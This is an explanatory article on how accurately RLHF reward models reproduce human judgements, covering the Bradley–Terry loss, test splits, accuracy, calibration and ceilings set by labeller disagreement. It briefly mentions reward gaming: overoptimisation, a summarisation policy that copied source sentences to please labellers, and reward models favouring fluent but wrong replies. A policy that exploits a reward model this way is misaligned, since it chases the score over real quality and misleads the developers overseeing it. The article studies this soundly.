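# Reward-model fidelity: how accurately a learned model of human feedback reproduces the judgements behind it

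## What a reward model is and what it is supposed to reproduce

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to the output of another system, such as a chatbot's answer or a summary of an article. Developers train it on feedback from people, aiming for high scores on outputs that people would judge good. The reward model then stands in for those people as developers further train the system that produces the outputs, known as the policy, to earn higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model's fidelity is how accurately its scores reproduce the human judgements behind the feedback.

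### Why developers use a predictor

People use reward models mainly to save time and money. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods for text generation, points out that asking people about every output is generally too slow and expensive. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a study from the AI company OpenAI, collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. Its main training runs each lasted a million episodes, and every episode produced a summary that needed a score. Without a reward model, people would have had to supply about fifteen times as many judgements for a single run, and training would have had to wait for them.

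Developers could instead define a good output explicitly, or have people write good outputs for the policy to copy, and both methods work for some tasks. But questions of tone, politeness and harmlessness rarely have one correct answer, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected feedback to help most where people have complex intuitions that are easy to express by choosing but hard to formalize.

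### Two early studies

Two older studies remain useful because they describe in detail where their labels came from. Stiennon and colleagues used reward models with up to 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) for their main results. Bai and colleagues, who built a chat assistant at the AI company Anthropic, used reward models with up to 52 billion for theirs. The policies trained in both studies are now several generations old.

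The summarisation study used posts from the discussion site Reddit, where authors often add a short summary of their post. After filtering, the researchers had 123,169 posts and kept about 5% of them for validation. For each post they collected summaries from several sources, including the policy at its current stage, earlier models and the post's author. They sent these in pairs to labellers, who compared them. The labellers came from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. They did paid training on a shared set of examples, and the researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

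In the assistant study, crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork held open-ended conversations with a language model. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The first two rounds of collection yielded about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm, and a later round added 22,000 for helpfulness. The researchers selected workers by spot-checking the quality of their writing, and did not filter them by how often their choices matched other people's.

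### From a labeller's screen to a score

One comparison, drawn at random from the summarisation study, involves a veterinary assistant's post about fleas. The assistant writes that the usual treatments have stopped working, that only a drug called Comfortis still helps, and that reports of severe reactions in dogs are a worry. Summary A wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas now resist. Summary B says that nothing has worked and that Comfortis is not a long-term solution, which also doesn't quite match the post.

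The labeller first reads the two summaries without the post and writes down what each seems to mean, which brings out ambiguities. The labeller then reads the post and marks a point on a nine-point scale, from confidence that A is better to confidence that B is. If the mark falls slightly on B's side, the resulting training example contains the post, the two summaries and a label marking B as the better one. It doesn't record how slight the preference was, because the training formula uses only the winner. Usually only one labeller compares each pair.

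Bai and colleagues simplified in much the same way. Their interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred one reply over the other, but they discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Lambert says in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on current practice, that almost everyone now reduces such judgements to a chosen and a rejected output.

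Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model by taking a language model that already wrote summaries and adding a final layer that outputs a single number. The network processes the post with summary A to produce one score, then the post with summary B to produce another. If the labeller chose B, training adjusts the network's parameters to raise B's score relative to A's. After one pass through all the comparisons, the network can score any summary of any post, including summaries that nobody has read.

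### The two losses

The size of each shift depends on the loss, a measure of error that training tries to make small. Write $x$ for the prompt (here, the post), $y$ for the output and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. If people have given ratings, that is, judgements of single outputs on a numerical scale, the standard choice is the squared error between the score and the rating $h$:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \big(r(x,y) - h\big)^2$$

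If a labeller gives a translation four stars and the model scores it 3.2, the squared-error loss is 0.64. Ratings are easy to use, but *Bridging the Gap* lists their drawbacks. People find it hard to reduce a complex text to one number, their scales differ, and two outputs of similar quality tend to get the same rating.

A comparison, a judgement of which of two outputs for the same prompt is better, spares the labeller the scale. It also leaves the developer without a number to fit. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It starts from the assumption that each output has a hidden positive strength $p$ and that output 1 beats output 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ turns this into a function of the difference in scores:

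$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice, also known as the cross-entropy. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser:

$$L_{\text{comparison}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

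Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this formula as the standard way to train a reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues used it.

If two summaries have scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) = 1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$, so the model puts the chance that a labeller prefers the first summary at about 69%. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller picks the first summary and 1.17 if they pick the second. The size of the loss gradient with respect to each score equals the probability the model assigned to the choice the labeller didn't make, which is 0.31 if they pick the first summary and 0.69 if they pick the second.

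Because of those pulls, the scores carry information about how often people choose each summary. Suppose 100 labellers judge this pair and 69 choose the first summary. Then 69 pulls of 0.31 in one direction cancel 31 pulls of 0.69 in the other, and the difference in scores stays at 0.8. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the share of people who make that choice. With one label per pair, though, the training data don't show these shares directly, so the network has to estimate them from similar pairs. Whether a reward model's probabilities match such shares on new cases is a separate question, called calibration.

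### What comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to both scores makes them 11.2 and 10.4, but the difference is still 0.8 and the probability is still 0.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that the Bradley–Terry probabilities don't change when the same amount is added to every score for a prompt, even if that amount differs between prompts. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between scores for the same prompt, but not their absolute level. A perfectly faithful reward model could give an excellent answer a score of −3, as long as worse answers to the same prompt scored lower.

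The size of the difference between two scores affects the prediction about people. Doubling both scores in the example raises the difference to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83. Under squared error, the level of the scores also matters, because adding a constant to every score would move them all away from the ratings.

Scores for different prompts are harder to interpret. If one summary of the flea post gets 1.2 and a summary of a post about wedding dresses gets 3.0, no labeller has judged the second better, because nobody compared the two. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that scores are comparable only between items that training comparisons connect, directly or through shared features. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but this moved every score by the same amount and so left any offset between individual posts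 unchanged.

All this assumes that people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, which they may not. Lambert notes that preferences drift, depend on framing, and can form cycles when the options are complex. A theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that when no set of scores can reproduce the true preferences, the best-fitting scores depend on which outputs the developers sampled for comparison. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. A developer who samples all three pairs equally gets three equal scores, which predict a 50% split for every pair. A developer who samples only A against B and B against C gets scores that rank A first and predict that people choose A over C about 84% of the time, when they actually do so 30% of the time.

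Comparisons also don't record why a person preferred one answer to another. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered with just the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, cautioned that political positions change and recommended checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer, perhaps because it was right, perhaps for its caution or its length. The label would be the same whatever the reason. Only many other comparisons, in which the more accurate answer isn't the longer one, can steer the reward model towards the right explanation. If they don't, the policy will be trained on a reward based on the wrong one. This can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

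### Three targets

People who ask whether a reward model is accurate may be comparing it with any of three things. The first is the set of recorded labels, the actual clicks. The second is the judgement of the wider group the labellers come from, meaning what such people would choose if many of them looked at the same pair. The third is the judgement the system's designers wanted.

The recorded label, the labeller pool's preference and the designers' preference can differ on a single pair. Suppose one labeller picked reply A, but seven in ten people from the same pool would have picked B. The designers, who favour cautious replies, wanted A. A reward model that gives A a probability of 0.3 matches the pool exactly but ranks B higher, contrary to both the recorded label and the designers' preference.

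Fidelity means accuracy about the recorded labels and about the group they sample. Agreement with the designers is a separate matter, and it depends at least as much on whom the designers hire and what they tell them as on the reward model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, similarly sorts the literature by the role labellers play. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. Coyne puts the summarisation study under extension, since it aimed for summaries that are good "according to our judgments", and the assistant study under evidence, since Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. A labeller's disagreement with the researchers was therefore an error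 in the summarisation study but data in the assistant study.

A few people can produce most of the labels. In the assistant study's early phase, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Some labels may also not express a judgement at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual procedure assumes that people have a preference about each output and that the task captures it, but survey research has long found that people answer questions on which they have no view. When they removed the least consistent labellers from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They grant that choices between clearly better and clearly worse outputs probably reflect real preferences, and unstable answers are most likely on value-laden questions such as harm.

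A faithful reward model can also reproduce a bad judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident tone even though the answer is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues describe a real case from an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, in which labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source. The trained policy copied heavily, and its summaries pleased the labellers but disappointed the researchers. A reward model that accurately reproduced the labellers' judgements could have produced this result. In response, Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers more closely, gave them regular feedback and used a shared chat room for questions.

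Anthropic told its crowd workers that lying is not helpful, but its researchers did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. A reward model that scores such replies highly is accurate in the narrow sense that it reproduces the workers' preferences.

Another of Bai and colleagues' examples is harder to interpret. They tested their reward model on two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. The first admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The second was fluent and detailed but wrong in places, and the reward model scored it much higher. The model may have learned the crowd workers' preference for polished writing. But the researchers had written the second reply themselves, and the model had been trained only on machine-written replies, so the score may equally be an error on unfamiliar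 text. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing which of the two replies the workers themselves preferred.

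## Measuring agreement on cases the model has not seen

A reward model with billions of parameters can partly memorise its training comparisons, so agreement with them is weak evidence of fidelity. Testers therefore keep some human judgements out of training. They have the trained model score the outputs in this held-out data, then check how well the scores match people's choices.

### What to hold out

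The easiest method is to pool all the comparisons and set some aside at random for testing. Bai and colleagues set aside 5% in their standard split, but 35% when they studied calibration, which requires more test data.

A random split overstates agreement when several comparisons share a prompt. Suppose a labeller has compared three summaries of one post, preferring A to B, B to C, and A to C. If the first two comparisons land in the training set, training pushes A's score above B's and B's above C's. The reward model will then get the held-out comparison of A with C right, even if it has learned only how to rank these three texts.

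Conversations can leak test answers into the training data more directly. In the assistant study, a conversation typically contained about four comparisons, and the reply the worker chose became part of the context for the next one. A training example from the third turn therefore contains the winning reply from the second. If a tester held out 5% of individual comparisons at random, a test comparison from a conversation of four would have at least one other comparison from that conversation in the training set more than 99.9% of the time. With 35% held out, the figure would still be 96%. Splitting by conversation or by prompt removes the problem, provided that near-identical prompts are also kept on the same side of the split.

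A test on held-out prompts still has the same people judging the same systems. To test whether a reward model can predict other people's judgements, researchers must hold out every judgement by some of the labellers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. To test whether it can judge an unfamiliar system's writing, they must hold out everything that system wrote. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes a test set that grew as labellers delivered weekly batches of comparisons. Many of the comparisons were between outputs of the latest chat model, and the researchers held out 1,000 examples from each batch.

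### Pairwise accuracy and ties

The commonest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred output has the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of comparisons with } r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)}{n}$$

Random guessing gives 50% agreement, unless there are ties. A reward model may give both outputs the same score, especially if it scores in whole numbers. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts equal scores as errors. People may also find two outputs equally good. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and left out tied votes. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models for robots, kept ties and had the model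 answer "win", "lose" or "tie". A random guess among three answers is right only a third of the time, so 60% on the *TrustRoboReward* test would be a better result than 60% on the Chatbot Arena votes.

Measured accuracy also depends on the share of close calls in the test set. Touvron and colleagues asked labellers how much better the chosen answer was and reported accuracy separately for each rating. Their helpfulness reward model got 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs right, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Its overall accuracy was 63.2%. Leaving out the last group, as Bai and colleagues did in their own data, would have raised that figure without any change to the reward model.

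The mix of easy and hard pairs can also change during a project. As Meta's chat model improved, labellers marked more and more pairs as nearly equal. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they looked only at pairs in which both replies scored highly. A reward model that is 63% accurate on late, evenly matched pairs may therefore be better than one that is 70% accurate on early pairs.

### How precise an accuracy figure is

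Suppose a reward model gets 70% of 1,000 held-out pairs right. Another 1,000 pairs from the same source would give a slightly different figure. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0145$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 2.8 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many pairs.

Accuracy on a small test set can be misleading. Bai and colleagues compared the choices of their researchers, crowd workers and reward models on about 320 test comparisons. Reward-model accuracy was several points lower on these than on the full test set, and they suspected that the subsample was unrepresentative. With 320 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so chance could explain the drop.

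The formula gives too narrow an interval when comparisons come in clusters. A reward model that misreads a request will probably get several comparisons from that conversation wrong. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons come from 250 conversations, four from each, and correctness has a correlation of 0.2 between comparisons from the same conversation. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the margin widens from 2.8 points to 3.6. Testers can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole conversations with replacement and measuring how much the accuracy varies.

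Two reward models should face the same pairs. Suppose one gets 72% of 1,000 pairs right and another gets 69%. If they had faced different pairs, the margin on the 3-point difference would be about 4 points, and the result would be inconclusive. Now suppose they faced the same pairs: both were right on 650, both were wrong on 240, only the better model was right on 70, and only the weaker one on 40. The 890 pairs with a shared outcome add nothing to the difference, and the margin shrinks to about 2 points. The lead of 70 to 40 is then hard to put down to chance. (Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.)

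These intervals leave out error introduced by software. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a newsletter article about a popular testing tool, describes a reward model whose accuracy on the same 985 prompts rose from 76.4% to 77.6%, a net change of 11 pairs, when the number of texts processed at once went from 1 to 20. Small numerical differences can reverse the ranking of two outputs with close scores. In a worse case, a bug in the code for one type of network gave five copies of the same text scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. The article gives an expected error of 1–3% for most accuracy results, so a one-point lead between figures from two laboratories is weak evidence that one model is better.

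### Measuring the predicted probabilities

Accuracy does not reflect how large a score difference is. The Bradley–Terry model turns each difference into a probability, so two reward models with the same accuracy can predict very different probabilities. The table below uses invented data for ten comparisons. Each gap is the score of the output the labeller chose minus the score of the other output, so a negative gap is an error. Model 2's scores are three times Model 1's.

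| Number of comparisons | Model 1: gap | Model 1: probability of the labeller's choice | Model 2: gap | Model 2: probability of the labeller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 2 | −0.41 | 0.40 | −1.22 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 4.16 | 0.985 |
| 1 | −1.39 | 0.20 | −4.16 | 0.015 |

Both models are right on seven comparisons out of ten. To compare their probabilities, write $p_i$ for the probability that a model gave to the labeller's actual choice in comparison $i$. Two common measures are

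$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i \qquad\qquad \text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)^2$$

Log loss is the training loss for comparisons, averaged over held-out data. Lower is better for both log loss and the Brier score. A model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ and a Brier score of 0.25.

Calibration needs groups of comparisons, because a single choice can't show whether 60% was the right prediction. The tester sorts the comparisons into bins by predicted probability and works out how often the predicted event happened in each bin. Plotting the observed frequency against the average prediction gives a calibration curve, which for a perfectly calibrated model is the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average distance from that diagonal, weighted by the size of the bins:

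$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|f_m - \bar{p}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of comparisons in bin $m$, $f_m$ the observed frequency and $\bar{p}_m$ the average prediction.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 70% | 70% | 50% (guessing) |
| Log loss | 0.587 | 0.797 | 0.693 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.250 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.178 | 0 |

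Model 1 is perfectly calibrated on these ten cases. In five comparisons it gave the higher-scored response a 60% chance of being chosen, and labellers chose that response three times. In the other five it gave 80%, and they chose the higher-scored response four times. Model 2 gave the same responses 77% and 98.5%. Its one error at 98.5% accounts for more than half of its total log loss, which is higher than if it had predicted 50% every time. A single comparison can add at most 1 to the sum in the Brier score, so Model 2 still does slightly better than chance by that measure.

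The last column shows why a model should not be judged by calibration alone. If the outputs in each pair are listed in random order, the first wins half the time, so a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Log loss and the Brier score reflect both calibration and the ability to tell good outputs from bad.

The order in which a dataset stores the two outputs can spoil a calibration curve. Many datasets always list the winner first, so if the tester bins the predicted probability that the first output wins, the first output will win 100% of the time in every bin, whatever the model predicts. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each comparison twice, once in each order. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the preferred item always came second, and the diagrams cover only half of the probability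 range.

Some reward models also give an uncertainty interval around each score. *RewardUQ* counts such a model's prediction as confident if the intervals for the two outputs don't overlap, and reports the share of all comparisons on which the prediction is confident but wrong.

Dividing Model 2's scores by three would make them identical to Model 1's. Testers can estimate such a factor from some held-out comparisons, as long as they check the result on others. The correction wouldn't change which answer scores highest, but it could matter in reinforcement learning. There, a penalty for drifting away from the original policy is usually subtracted from the reward, and tripling the scores makes that penalty relatively weaker.

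### Calibration in practice

Bai and colleagues grouped held-out comparisons by score difference and plotted each group's accuracy against the logistic curve. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harm data were slightly underconfident, meaning that workers chose the higher-scored reply somewhat more often than predicted. The researchers concluded that the scores reliably predicted how often people would prefer a reply, provided the replies resembled the training data and their scores stayed within the range tested.

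Touvron and colleagues also called their reward models well calibrated, but they measured whether better answers tend to get higher scores. Three people rated each answer on a seven-point scale, and the researchers plotted the average reward-model score for each level of rating. This plot can't show whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Tripling every score, as with Model 2, would stretch the plot but leave the average scores in the same order.

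Meta's score differences may not have been accurate probabilities, because the researchers had changed the loss to $-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$, where the margin $m$ is larger when the labeller's preference is stronger. In a test on the helpfulness model, a small margin raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, and a larger one gave 62.9%. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes. For a pair on which people split 69 to 31, the ordinary loss leads to a score difference of 0.8, which gives the correct probability of 69%. If every label carried a margin of 1, the best difference would be 1.36, which gives 80%. Touvron and colleagues suggested more work on calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of scores.

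In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on a widely used benchmark and found that calibration correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy. Someone who picks a reward model for its accuracy will therefore often, but not always, get good calibration too.

Their paper also explains how a good calibration curve can hide errors. Suppose that, for each of a set of coding questions and an equal number of medical questions, a reward model predicts a 70% chance that people will choose the answer it scores higher. People actually choose that answer 80% of the time on the coding questions and 60% of the time on the medical ones. Both groups fall in the same bin and average 70%, so the curve shows no error. Separate curves for each kind of prompt would reveal the problem, though each would rest on less data.

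*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry score isn't the probability that an answer is correct. Anyone who needs that probability has to fit a further function to convert the score. Touvron and colleagues faced a similar problem when filtering unsafe answers by score. They chose a cut-off of 0.15 on their safety model's scale and checked it against labelled test data. About 89% of the answers below the cut-off were unsafe, and the filter caught 55% of all unsafe answers.

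### Measures for ratings

When people have rated single outputs, testers can compare scores with ratings directly. The mean squared error is the training loss for ratings, averaged over held-out ratings $h$. Pearson correlation measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line, from −1 to 1:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

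Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of values, so only the order counts. Suppose people rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 10. The order is right, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.875, because the last score is far above the straight line through the other three. The mean squared error is 9.75, nearly all of it from the last answer.

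Mean squared error makes sense only for a reward model that learned the rating scale. A model trained on comparisons could order every pair correctly and still have a large error, because comparisons don't fix the overall level of its scores. But if every score is within half a point of the true score, the model can misorder only outputs whose true scores differ by less than one point. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a version of this for averages, showing that reducing the mean squared error also reduces an upper bound on the share of misordered pairs.

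### From correlation to accuracy

Under some assumptions, a correlation translates exactly into pairwise accuracy. Suppose each output has a true score, and that across outputs for the same prompt the true scores and the reward model's scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Draw two outputs independently. Let $T$ be the difference in their true scores and $R$ the difference in their reward-model scores, each divided by its standard deviation. These differences also have correlation $\rho$, so

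$$R = \rho\,T + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;E$$

where $E$ is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent of $T$. The reward model orders the pair correctly when $T$ and $R$ have the same sign.

Now plot $T$ against $E$. The resulting point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. One line through the origin separates positive from negative values of $T$, another does the same for $R$, and the angle between the lines is $\arccos\rho$. The signs differ in two opposite wedges of that angle, which together take up a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the full circle. Therefore

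$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 70% requires $\arcsin\rho$ to be $0.2\pi$, or 36 degrees, which gives a correlation of about 0.59. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 67%, 0.8 to 80% and 0.9 to 86%.

The accuracy in this formula is agreement with the true score. Agreement with one labeller's choice will usually be lower, because people's choices vary, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. The correlation also has to come from outputs for the same prompt. If a tester pools all prompts, differences between easy and hard prompts can raise or lower the correlation without changing the result of any comparison.

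Kendall correlation has a simpler link to pairwise accuracy, one that doesn't need the normal distribution. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a reward model that orders 70% of pairs correctly has a Kendall correlation of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 with the true ranking.

### One reward model by several measures

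A reward model's measured agreement with people can depend on the kind of judgement being tested. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 4 billion parameters to judge videos of robots at work. It can rate progress on a task in one video from 1 to 5, or say which of two videos is better. On 1,000 randomly chosen test cases, its ratings of single videos had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 with human judgements, and its comparisons of pairs had a correlation of 0.55. RoboReward, an earlier model of the same size, had correlations of 0.38 and 0.49.

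A Spearman correlation of 0.42 would mean about 64% pairwise accuracy if the assumptions behind the arcsine formula held, but this is only a rough guide because a five-point scale produces many ties. The researchers take the higher figure for pairs as evidence that pairwise verdicts match people better, but ratings and verdicts are different kinds of answer, so the two figures are hard to compare directly. With 1,000 cases, the 95% margin on a correlation of 0.42 is about 0.05, so the lead of 0.04 over RoboReward is weak evidence of a real difference until it is tested on matched cases.

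On the full test set of 7,030 cases with human labels, the same model's ratings of task progress scored 76 out of 100. The researchers divided the average error by 4, the largest error possible, and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 76 means the ratings were off by almost a full point on average. If the human ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, answering 3 every time would score 70. The model's three-way accuracy on pairs of videos was 83%, much further above chance.

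### Measures that rank whole systems

Some tests measure how well a reward model ranks the chatbots that wrote the answers. Frick and colleagues used 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons between 20 chatbots. For each reward model, they ranked the chatbots by how often the model rated their answers higher, then compared this ranking with the one from human votes, using Spearman and Kendall correlation. They also checked whether each chatbot's predicted win rates against the other 19 correlated with its actual ones, and computed a Brier score against the human ranking.

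Twenty chatbots form 190 pairs, so each model's Kendall correlation gives the number of pairs it put in the wrong order. Besides trained reward models, the table includes Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model from Google that the researchers prompted to act as a judge.

| Model in the test by Frick and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman correlation of rankings | Chatbot pairs in the wrong order |
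|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 17 of 190 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 65.7% | 0.97 | 9 of 190 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 0.81 | 31 of 190 |

A model that gets a third of individual comparisons wrong can still rank chatbots almost perfectly, because each chatbot appears in about 1,600 comparisons and many of the errors cancel. Errors that consistently favour one chatbot don't cancel, so a reward model that overrates long answers, for example, will rank a wordy chatbot too high however many comparisons there are. Gemini was slightly less accurate than Athene on single comparisons but made about half as many mistakes in the ranking, so its errors probably favoured particular chatbots less.

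A reward model can rank chatbots correctly without judging individual answers well. A model that recognised each chatbot's style and always preferred the stronger chatbot would reproduce the human ranking exactly, but it would be wrong whenever the weaker chatbot gave the better answer. Recognising chatbots by their style would be of no use during reinforcement learning, because all the outputs come from one policy.

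## How far disagreement among people limits accuracy

No reward model can match every held-out label if people judge the same pair differently. Stiennon and colleagues describe a hard case from their summarisation study, a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite expressed, and doubts about her bridal party. Summary B is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying and causing offence, so it misses most of the post. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. A reward model must score one summary higher, so it can match at most four of the seven labels, or 57%.

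The researchers picked this case because it split the labellers almost evenly. The same limit applies, less severely, to every comparison on which people differ. The accuracy ceiling is the highest pairwise accuracy that any predictor could reach, given how much the labels vary.

### The ceiling and the agreement rate

Suppose a share $p$ of labellers prefers the first of two outputs, and the test label comes from one labeller drawn at random. The best predictor always picks the more popular output and is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Two labellers drawn at random agree if both prefer the first output or both prefer the second, which has probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.8$, the best predictor is right 80% of the time, but two labellers agree only 68% of the time.

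| Share preferring the more popular output | Best predictor is right | Two labellers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single labeller predicts other people's judgements poorly because labellers sometimes hold the minority view, whereas a reward model can predict the majority view every time.

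Testers rarely know $p$ for each comparison, but they can measure the average agreement rate $A$ by giving some comparisons to two people. That is enough to put bounds on the average ceiling $C$. Let $d = |2p - 1|$ be the majority's lead, which is 0.6 for an 80–20 split. For one comparison,

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1+d}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1+d^2}{2}$$

Averaging over the test set, with a bar for the average, gives $C = (1+\bar{d})/2$ and $A = (1+\overline{d^2})/2$. Because $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $d^2$ is never larger than $d$, so $A$ can't exceed $C$. An average of squares is also never smaller than the square of the average, so $\bar{d} \le \sqrt{\overline{d^2}} = \sqrt{2A-1}$. Therefore

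$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If two people agree on 73% of comparisons, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting one person's choices is between 73% and about 84%. The ceiling is 73% if people are unanimous on 46% of the comparisons and split evenly on the other 54%. It is about 84% if they split 84–16 on every comparison. Real data will usually fall in between.

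### What the bounds assume

The derivation assumes that labellers judge independently. When the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study labelled comparisons themselves, they agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time, depending on difficulty, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Putting 95% into the formula would give a ceiling of 95% to 97%, far too high for labels from people working alone.

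It also assumes that the two people whose agreement is measured and the person who supplies the test label are interchangeable members of the same pool. In the summarisation study, labellers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A rate measured at one end of that range is of little use for estimating agreement on a test set from the other end.

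Finally, there must be no ties. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement between labellers and researchers only on comparisons where both had a preference. Including the other comparisons and making people choose would probably have lowered agreement.

On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If both groups judged the same pairs independently, agreement between them couldn't exceed the higher of the two groups' internal agreement rates. But the standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so chance could explain the difference. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, so a reward model could correctly predict an individual labeller's choice at most 83% of the time.

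### Matching the agreement rate

A model can keep improving after it reaches the rate at which people agree with each other, for the reasons the bounds above show. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, cites simulations by Richie, Grover and Tsui from 2022 in which agreement was not an upper limit on a model's performance. People often miss this because they treat the agreement rate as human performance, and conclude that a model which reaches it has nothing left to learn.

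Stiennon and colleagues tested reward models trained only on summaries of Reddit posts by having them judge summaries of news articles. They noted that the model with 6.7 billion parameters matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers matched each other (66.9%). The model may still have had much room to improve, because at that rate of agreement between labellers, the ceiling on a model's accuracy could be as high as 79%.

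The model could have been at its ceiling only if people were unanimous on about a third of the news pairs and split evenly on nearly all the rest. If the share of people preferring the first summary varied uniformly from 0 to 100% across pairs, agreement between people would be about the same (67%), but the ceiling would be 75%.

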